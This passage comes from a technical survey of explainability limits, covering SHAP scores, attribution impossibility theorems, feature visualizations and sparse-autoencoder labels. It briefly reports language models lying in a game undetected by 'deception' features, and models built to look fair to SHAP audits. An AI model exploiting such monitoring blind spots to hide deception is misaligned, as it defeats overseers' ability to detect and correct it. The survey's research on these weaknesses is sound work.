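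Huang and Marques-Silva reply that people do read the scores as measures of relevance, and that the method's proponents encouraged them to. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That is true if "influence" means any effect on the model's expected output, but a reader could easily take the statement to be about what decided this particular prediction.

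There is some evidence that users misinterpret the scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Another study cited in the paper found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. These findings show that many users don't have the average in mind, but not that they have the logical notion of relevance in mind instead.

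Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP's popularity cannot establish its rigour. They quote a 2025 defence of the method that points to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations, and they call for reassessing the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable where a conclusion depends on a feature having decided an outcome, but less urgent where it depends only on the feature's average influence.

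### Which average?

When features are correlated, the user has to choose between the conditional and marginal value functions, and even people who want an average disagree about which to use. The Boolean examples avoid this dispute because their features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for the marginal function in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They reason that to explain a model, we should ask what it would output if someone set its inputs to given values. In causal terms this is an intervention, so the marginal function is also called *interventional*. The conditional function can credit a feature that the model ignores. On this view, the marginal function was the right one for the SHAP software to estimate, and the mistake was to treat it as an approximation to the conditional one.

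Kumar and colleagues think neither option is good. Conditional scores depend on which features the user lists. If we add a third feature to the OR example that always equals $x_2$, the model's behavior doesn't change, but the score of $x_1$ rises from 0.375 to 0.417. $x_2$ and its copy score −0.083 each, which doesn't add up to the old −0.125. If one of these two features were a protected characteristic and the other a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers.

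Marginal scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur, as with the ring-shaped data in the previous section, and training does little to constrain those outputs. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on SHAP's artificial inputs, so that the explanations look fair.

They also describe a problem with both functions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its expected output stays at 0 until every feature is fixed, so all the features get equal scores. For example, if two features have the values 10 and 0.1, each scores 0.5.

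When two features are correlated, causal knowledge can help, for instance by letting the user give all the credit to the one that causes the other. Kumar and colleagues object that the scores then depend on how much the user knows about causes. The dispute continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) maintains that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context.

### Scores that respect relevance

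The failures occur even when the two functions agree, so neither side of that dispute has a way to recover logical relevance. Comparing the input with a single baseline doesn't recover it either. With $(0,1)$ as the baseline, the OR example gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the irrelevant feature looks as important as the relevant one.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, at first concluded that the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation was fundamentally flawed. A year later they blamed only the value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace the expected output with a yes-or-no test:

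$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If we reveal the features in random order, a feature's corrected score is the probability that the prediction becomes guaranteed when we reveal that feature. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the same formula to measure how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

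A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature to a set can't destroy a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel out. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal set that loses its guarantee when that feature is removed, so at least one of the feature's contributions is positive.

| Model and input | Shapley values | Corrected scores |
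|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 0) | 0.375, −0.125 | 1, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 |
| Four-feature model at (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, 0.17 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0 |

The corrected scores leave out a good deal of information. They are never negative, so the approved applicant's bad payment record does not show up. They also ignore the size of any change in the output. For a model that outputs a number, the user has to choose how large a change counts, and the scores can depend on that choice. Consider a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$, and otherwise outputs −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1)$ the ordinary Shapley values are 0 and 0.25, although $x_1$ alone guarantees the output. If the user tolerates changes of up to 0.4, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. With a tolerance of 0.6, an output of 1.5 no longer counts as a change, so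 fixing $x_2$ is also enough, and each feature scores 0.5.

The corrected scores are also harder to compute, even for some circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. Létoffé and colleagues propose a compromise that needs less computation: running the usual SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. But the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid this error in general. For a yes-or-no classifier that outputs 1, as in the OR example, the substitute model is identical to the original, so its scores are the same.

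A tool called nuSHAP, which Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) introduced in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, estimates the corrected scores themselves. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top few features. They report essentially no correlation. That is a fair description of the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0, but not of the iris flower data, where it was 0.84. (The iris data have only four features, which leaves little room for disagreement.)

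For complex models, nuSHAP can't check every possible input, so it uses a sample of inputs to test whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. It misses any counterexample outside the sample. If the sample is a training set with continuous features, it may contain no other row with exactly the applicant's income. Income then passes as a guarantee of the decision only because there is no other row to test it against.

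## Can an attribution be both faithful and stable?

The corrected scores in the previous section repair one formula. Other theorems show that no attribution method can have certain desirable properties all at once. The properties in conflict are usually faithfulness, meaning that the scores reflect what the model does, and stability, meaning that the scores stay the same when the input changes slightly or when someone retrains the model.

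### More parameters than scores

On each linear piece of a network of rectified linear units, the output is $w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$ and bias $b$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, considered two properties that an attribution for such a network might have. The first, *weak dependence*, requires all inputs on the same piece to get the same scores, since the model applies the same formula to them. The second is that a user can calculate the output from the scores and the input. For methods with a baseline, the user instead calculates the difference between two outputs from the scores at both points. Any method with completeness has this property, because its scores add up to that difference.

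No attribution method is both faithful and stable for all piecewise-linear models. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ weights and a bias, but an attribution has only $D$ scores to describe them. If the scores vary continuously with the weights and the bias, two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores. Users then can't calculate the output from the scores at every input on the piece, because the two functions give different outputs for some of those inputs. Without continuity, a method could avoid this problem by encoding two numbers in the digits of one score.

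The plain gradient gives the weights but omits the bias. Integrated gradients preserves the total but does not satisfy weak dependence, which leads to odd results. In an example from the paper, the model is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the scores are $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2,2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4,4)$. The more important feature appears to change from the second to the first, although the model is three times as sensitive to the first as to the second at all three inputs.

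The conflict disappears for networks without biases, and when the input and the baseline lie on the same piece. Srinivas and Fleuret's own solution is to give scores to the biases as well:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,x_i + \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}\,b_k.$$

These *full gradients* have both properties, but there is one for every bias in the network, which is far too many to read. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore combine them into a single picture. They acknowledge that this picture is again an ordinary attribution, so it can't have both properties.

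### A good fit in one place

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that the best attribution method depends on which inputs matter to the user. It proves that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original model around the input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both match the slopes of the two models, but SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, while integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, shrinks the input towards zero by a random factor. KernelSHAP switches random sets of features off and matches the models' outputs.

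They prove that an explanation which fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let $d$ be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best simple model. Any simple model used as an explanation then has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and it fails in any neighbourhood that contains that input. For example, take $f(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1. The gradient at $x = 1$ gives the line $2x - 1$, which is accurate nearby but equals −3 at $x = -1$, where the model outputs 1. The best line for the whole interval is the flat line at 1/2, whose largest error is 1/2, so $d = 1/2$.

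The theorem alone is weak, because the bad neighbourhood may be one that no user cares about. The experiments are more useful. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed, counting a smaller change as better. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were among the best methods. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. A benchmark that replaces features with zero therefore has a built-in bias towards some methods.

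### Advice that has to jump

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study two properties of attributions. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a change that would get the user a good enough decision, whenever such a change is within the user's reach. Only the attribution's direction matters. The second property is robustness, a form of stability that requires the scores to vary continuously with the input so that similar people get similar explanations. For any reasonable way of measuring what users want from the model's output, they construct a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

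One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile photo only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. Let $x$ be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the site accepts photos with $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$, and the user can change $x$ by at most 1.2.

A user with $x$ between 0.2 and 1 can succeed only by making the background lighter, so the score must be positive. Between −1 and −0.2, only a darker background works, so the score must be negative. From −0.2 to 0.2, both changes work and the score can have either sign, but it can't be zero because zero doesn't indicate a direction. A continuous score would have to equal zero somewhere between $x = −0.5$ and $x = 0.5$, but zero isn't allowed anywhere in that range.

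The conflict depends on how much users can change $x$. If they can change it by only 0.8, nobody with $x$ strictly between −0.2 and 0.2 can get a photo accepted. A score of zero is then allowed in that range, and the score can be $x$ itself.

Since SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are continuous, they must sometimes fail to provide recourse. For example, for the model $x^2$, SmoothGrad gives a score of $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$, although a move in either direction would raise the output. Counterfactual explanations, which direct the user to the nearest acceptable input, always provide recourse when it is available, so they must sometimes jump, as they do at $x = 0$ in the photo example.

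This jump seems fairly harmless. Two people with almost identical photos may get opposite advice, but both will succeed if they follow it. Fokkema and colleagues prioritize recourse over continuity. The jump would be more annoying for someone who retook the photo and was then told to do the reverse. A list of every direction that works would prevent that, because as $x$ rises past 0.2, the list no longer includes darkening the background but still includes lightening it.

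Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears when the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The user's input then has only one nearest accepted input, which moves continuously as the user's input changes. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a single quadratic feature can break it.

### Two good models, opposite rankings

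The explanation a person receives can also change because the lender has retrained the model. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by the independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads, examines whether a ranking of features can stay the same after retraining. Here $\varphi_j(f)$ is the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. A ranking is *faithful* to $f$ if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class, and it is a *full ranking* if it orders every pair of features without ties.

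The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*, which means that for some pair of features there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f').$$

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and full. Because it is full, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

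This is close to observing that one list cannot match two lists that disagree, and the paper describes its proof as deliberately simple. The proof doesn't use the fact that the two models are about equally good, but that fact matters because otherwise one could discard the worse model and keep the better one's ranking.

Correlated features make such pairs of models easy to find. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$, and the features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98. The models $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ each leave only about 0.25% of the variance in the outcome unexplained. Yet $x_1$ has three times the SHAP importance of $x_2$ in the first model and a third of it in the second. More generally, if exchanging two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking of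 the two features.

*The Attribution Impossibility* misdescribes a result by Bilodeau and colleagues. It says they proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both, such as integrated gradients and marginal SHAP. The mistake is easy to make because the paper uses "complete" to mean a full ranking, but none of its proofs depend on the mistake.

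### How unequal, and how often?

For gradient boosting, the paper goes further and predicts how lopsided the scores will be. Boosting builds a model from many decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Suppose two features have correlation $\rho$ and the first tree happens to split on feature $j$. The part of $k$ that $j$ doesn't already account for has a variance of $1 - \rho^2$, compared with 1 for the whole feature. The authors assume that later trees divide their splits between the two features in the ratio $1 : (1-\rho^2)$ and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. It follows that

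$$\frac{\varphi_j(f)}{\varphi_k(f)} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is about 5.3 when $\rho = 0.9$. Their own measurements of the split ratio are much lower at high correlations.

| Ratio of splits | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.7$ | $\rho = 0.9$ | $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
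| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

A single split can capture only a little of a feature's signal, and correcting for this brings the formula close to the results for trees of depth 1. For deeper trees, the formulas are meant as order-of-magnitude predictions.

They checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The core contradiction needs no axioms, only the Rashomon property as a hypothesis. The ratio needs nine axioms, among them the assumptions about splits, and the results on averaging need up to 16. Lean confirms that the ratio follows from the axioms, but it can't confirm that real trees obey them, and the table shows that they often don't. (The work in Lean was still worth doing, since it exposed two contradictions in the original axioms.)

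There is better evidence for the mechanism than for the formula. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) varied only the number of trees. Adding trees to a single boosted model made importance more concentrated on one feature of a correlated group. When they divided the same number of trees among independent models and averaged the scores, the concentration stayed flat.

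*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable rankings are. For each one, the authors trained 20 boosted models with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

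A swap between two minor features is enough to count a dataset in the 68%, although the paper's introduction describes that figure as the share of datasets in which the "most important feature" changes. Datasets with more features also have more chances to fail, and the rate was 35% for those with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The paper calls 68% conservative because 20 models will often miss a pair that is truly at the 10% threshold. But errors in the other direction are likely too. By the paper's own calculation, a pair whose true rate of disagreement is 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold by chance, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for this to happen.

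In a dataset of breast tumours, the largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed between 48% of pairs of models. Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the same data, with 87% of feature pairs unstable. Sampling error in the SHAP estimates did not account for all of this instability, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when one fixed network was explained 20 times with different background samples. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

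Correlation alone isn't enough to cause this, however. In real data from the online lender Lending Club, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important, so no pair was unstable. It's unclear how much more important one feature has to be. Two of the paper's experiments used a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, but the order flipped 48% of the time in one and never in the other.

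### Averaging over many models

If no ranking can be faithful, stable and full, the user has to give up one of these properties. The proposed method, DASH, gives up the full ranking. It trains many models independently and averages their SHAP importances for each feature. When two features play the same role in the data, the models that favour one balance those that favour the other, so the features tie in the average. With a finite number of models the tie is almost never exact, so in practice the user tests whether the gap is larger than chance would explain and treats the features as tied if it isn't.

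The number of models needed depends on how close the features are. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between their average importances, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, from one model to the next, of the difference between their scores. The average over $M$ models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. For a normal distribution, the chance of getting the order wrong is 5% when the gap is 1.645 standard deviations, so

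$$M \ge \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For tumour perimeter and area, the average importances are 0.940 and 0.901, a gap of 0.039. This is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.26. The formula gives $2.71 \times 0.26^2 / 0.039^2$, or about 120 models. If the gap were half of $\sigma$, 11 models would be enough. If the gap were zero, no number of models would determine the order, and reporting a tie would be correct.

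In the reported experiment, the order of perimeter and area still flipped 30% of the time between averages of 25 models, but never between averages of 50. The formula, though, predicts that an average of 50 would still get the order wrong about 15% of the time. The likely explanation for the discrepancy is that only 50 models were available, so every average of 50 used the same models and gave the same order.

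The full version of DASH trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the poor ones and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. Many of these steps may be unnecessary. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues found that retraining with different seeds and averaging gave equally stable rankings. On the tumour data, DASH raised their stability score from 0.376 to 0.925 and plain averaging raised it to about 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs.

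### Explaining the model that is in use

Averaging doesn't change the lender's predictions, which still come from one model, and the average may not describe that model. Suppose the deployed model is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ from the earlier example. Averaged over many retrained models, the two features tie, which correctly summarizes what the data support. But the tie doesn't describe this model, whose output rises by 1.5 if an applicant raises $x_1$ by one unit and leaves $x_2$ alone, and by only 0.5 if the applicant does the reverse.

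*The Attribution Impossibility* distinguishes these two purposes. It notes that a fixed model has a perfectly reproducible ranking, and for debugging a deployed model it recommends reporting that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability. The warning is needed even when a model's explanation is certified as stable, because the certificate doesn't cover retraining. For rejected loan applicants, however, the paper recommends the average, so that the notice would cite income and debt-to-income ratio jointly. This keeps the wording stable, but the applicant presumably wants to know why the deployed model rejected them, and 24 of the 25 models in the average may have had no part in that decision.

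*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* raises the opposite objection, that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. The choice may well have been arbitrary when the developer trained the model, but once the developer deploys it, that model makes the decisions, so its quirks affect people and the other models' quirks don't. For a scientist who wants to learn which features predict a disease, however, one model's quirks are noise, and it is better to report the average across the set.

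The distinction matters most for audits. Suppose postcode, a proxy for race, is strongly correlated with income and about equally useful for prediction. The paper concludes that a SHAP audit of a single model for reliance on postcode is then a coin flip. That fairly describes whether an audit of a retrained model would give the same result. But a model trained with one seed may rely on postcode while one trained with another seed relies on income, and then both audits are correct. An auditor who averaged over 25 models would report a tie, and could miss that the model in use relies mostly on postcode.

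## Does a unit's strongest input show what the unit does?

A unit's strongest input shows one thing the unit responds to, but it doesn't reliably show how the unit responds to anything else. Researchers studying an image network often start by making a feature visualization for a single unit. The computer begins with random noise. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, then adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. It repeats these two steps many times.

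### Knowing only the extremes

Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who has seen a unit's visualization could predict the unit's activation for a new input. They treat the unit as a function $f$ whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. The user learns where the function is smallest and largest, and its values there:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

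This is generous to the user, because a real search may miss the true maximum and many users never look at the minimum. The user may then choose any rule $D$ that turns these four facts into a prediction for every input. The error is the largest gap, over all inputs, between the prediction and the unit's true output.

One rule is always available, which is to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ everywhere. Proposition 1 of the paper notes that this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

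$$\sup_x \bigl|f(x) - D(\Phi(f))(x)\bigr| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Theorem 1 shows that no rule is guaranteed to do better. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$, some unit $f'$ has the same visualization as $f$, and the error of $D$ on $f'$ is at least half the range. This holds for every possible visualization, so a clear and convincing picture is not evidence that the unit is predictable.

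The proof needs only two rising functions. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, and the user learns that the minimum activation is 0, at $x = 0$, and the maximum is 1, at $x = 1$. One unit rises slowly from 0 to 0.01 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.99, then jumps to 1. Another jumps to 0.99 by $x = 0.01$, then rises slowly to 1. At $x = 0.5$ their activations are about 0.005 and 0.995. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.495 for both units, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Steeper jumps can bring this error arbitrarily close to 0.5. The two units differ by about 0.99 at every point from 0.01 to 0.99, so the same problem occurs throughout that range.

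Theorem 2 covers an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. At $x = 0.5$ the right answer is "minimum" for the first unit and "maximum" for the second, but the user can't tell which unit they are looking at. Every rule gives the wrong answer at some input for some unit with the same visualization.

### What would the user have to know already?

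A user who knows something about the unit in advance can rule out some of these pairs. Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly strong assumptions about the unit.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, even roughly? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
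| The network minimises its expected training loss | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is made of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

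The two rising functions already account for several rows, since both are made of linear pieces and a neural network can compute either. The row about training loss is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't show that training on real photographs produces such units. The proof allows any data distribution and uses one for which the awkward function is the best possible fit.

For convex functions, the paper proves an error of only a quarter of the range, but the true worst case is nearly half. The straight line $f(x) = x$ and a function that stays at 0 until 0.99 are both convex, and they differ by 0.99 at $x = 0.99$, so any single estimate used for both is off by at least 0.495 for one of them.

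It is more surprising that prediction can fail for a linear function of two inputs. Compare

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9.$$

Both units have their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. When inputs have limits, as pixels do, the strongest input to a linear unit sets each pixel to one of its limits, which reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. If a linear unit has only one input, its minimum and maximum points are enough to determine it, because two points determine a line.

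The limit on slope is a partial exception. If the minimum is 0 at $x = 0$ and the maximum is 1 at $x = 1$, a unit whose slope never exceeds 1 has to be the straight line between them, so the user can predict it perfectly. For a limit $L$ between 1 and 2, the user can keep the error to $(L-1)/2$, which is 0.1 for $L = 1.2$. From $L = 2$ upwards, the guarantee is no better than the midpoint guess. In general, the user has to know $L$, and $L$ has to be less than twice the average slope between the two extremes. Ordinary image networks are much steeper than that, since changes too small to notice can reverse their output.

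### Do photographs take the same route?

These are again worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units like the ones in their proofs. They also tested an ordinary network, the image classifier Inception-V1, using units in its last layer that each respond to a known class, such as cats. If a visualization of the cat unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the earlier layers in much the same way as a photograph of a cat.

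They measured similarity in each layer by the rank correlation between activations, rescaled so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class. In many of these layers, a cat visualization was no more similar to a cat photograph than a pizza photograph was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

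Visualizations might score badly simply because they are strange images. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison with unfamiliar photographs, including a collection containing none of the classes the network had learned. Photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

The test covered ten classes, one network and one visualization method. It shows that visualizations activate the unit through a different path in the network than photographs do, but they can still show the right class. Passing the test wouldn't establish much either. If cows always stand on grass in the training data, a visualization of a grass detector might show a realistic cow on grass. It would pass the test even though the unit ignores cows. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network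 can change its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

Visualizations do help people somewhat. In earlier experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, participants saw a unit's visualizations and then picked which of two photographs activated it strongly. They beat chance, but the two photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, and natural photographs helped participants more than visualizations did. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows that people can sometimes succeed in such tests without understanding the unit. In its example, the reference photographs that activate the unit weakly make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, so a participant can choose correctly by elimination without knowing what the unit detects.

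### Labels from top-activating text

For language models, researchers usually collect real text instead of synthesising an input. They often study the features of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short label for it, such as "harmful requests". Real passages automatically pass the layer-by-layer test because they are natural inputs. But the theoretical problem remains, because two simple functions can share their top five or ten inputs and behave differently even on inputs close to those.

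In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we check a label only against the images that activate the unit, "animal" fits as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would show that "animal" is too broad, but the check leaves them out because they don't activate the unit.

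The choice of text also affects how a unit is described. In a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, reported in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one coordinate of the early language model BERT received three confident but incompatible descriptions, one from each of three collections of text. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for BERT's coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of random groups of sentences.

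Current practice is better than looking only at the strongest inputs. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) based each feature's label on up to ten top-activating passages plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of non-zero activations. Someone who sees all of these knows more than the user in the theorem, and can also test the label on new text. How well labels work is therefore largely an empirical question.

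### How well do the labels predict?

The experiments show that labels carry some information about activations, but not much. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used language models to predict the activations of 49 dictionary features of GPT-2 Small from their labels, on ordinary web text. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.33 for a commercial model and 0.19 for a small open model. Shuffling the labels among the features reduced both to between 0.01 and 0.02. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation, though some of the shortfall may come from the predictor rather than the label.

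Some features are clear even without a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to pick out the one passage in five that didn't activate a feature. They succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the other four passages came from the feature's strongest activations. The most interpretable features stayed clear at weak activations too, so their top examples are a fair guide to the rest.

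A label can still fail by being too broad, and the large number of features in a dictionary makes this worse. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), the same two researchers replaced part of a small language model with activations that another model had predicted from labels. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active at a time. Predictions that were right for 99% of the inactive features would still switch on about 330 by mistake. The actual figure was around 80%, which means about 6,500 mistakes. After the researchers adjusted the predictions to reduce these mistakes, the model did about as well as if they had replaced that part's output with zeros.

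Features can also fail to fire on text that resembles their top examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages like the ones that activated each feature. Most features fired reliably on the new text. But of 1,347 features with high label scores, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the originals, so bad imitations don't explain the result. The failure rates may be higher across the whole dictionary, because the researchers excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled for being rare or no longer firing on shortened excerpts. Larger dictionaries had less reliable features on average.

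A good published score is weak reassurance because the tests have problems. One common test marks words in a passage and asks whether they fit the label, but Chen found that one can often answer correctly without reading the label. On a reconstruction of the marks, a rule that only checked whether the middle word was marked scored 0.98, while language models that had read the label scored 0.84 (guessing scores 0.5). *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that on most tests the ten best-scoring features from one random draw of passages had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that trained networks often scored about the same as networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

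Labels for complex behaviour need particular caution. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that responded more to reasoning than to other text. Depending on the model and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features fired when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. For the others, the researchers could paraphrase the top-activating passages in ways that kept the reasoning but stopped the feature from firing. None of the features tracked reasoning through all the tests.

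*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested language models in a game in which they lied. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive in most examples of lying, so a monitor that watched those features would have missed most of the lies. A feature's top-activating passages don't show how often it fires when the model is lying. A developer would need to measure that on known lies before treating an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty.

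## Do matching activations show which algorithm a network runs?

Matching activations show that someone can steer a network as if it ran a certain algorithm, but not that the network runs it. The labels in the previous section were based on which text activates a feature, and a feature can be active without affecting the output. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it changes the activations. But Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the test is uninformative if researchers may use any alignment map.

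### Swapping part of a computation

Suppose a network takes four items as input and outputs "yes" if the first pair and the second pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm for this task computes $L$, whether the first pair matches, and $R$, whether the second pair matches, and outputs "yes" if $L$ and $R$ agree. Given the items A, A, B, C, the algorithm sets $L$ to true and $R$ to false, so it outputs "no". If we overwrite $L$ with "false" and leave $R$ alone, it outputs "yes".

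An *interchange intervention* makes the same change inside the network. The new value of $L$ comes from a second input, such as D, E, F, F, whose first pair doesn't match.

1. Run the network on both inputs up to some layer and record the activations.
2. Apply the alignment map $\phi$ to both sets of activations. It rewrites each set as a new list of numbers of the same length, some of which are supposed to hold $L$.
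3. In the first input's list, replace the numbers for $L$ with those from the second input's list.
4. Turn the edited list back into activations with the inverse map $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish its run.

If $\phi$ rewrites activations as $(u, w)$, where $u$ holds $L$ and $w$ holds everything else, the network finishes its run from

$$h' = \phi^{-1}(u_{\text{second}},\, w_{\text{first}}).$$

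The swap succeeds if the network now answers "yes". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps, across many input pairs, after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Guessing scores about 50% on this task.

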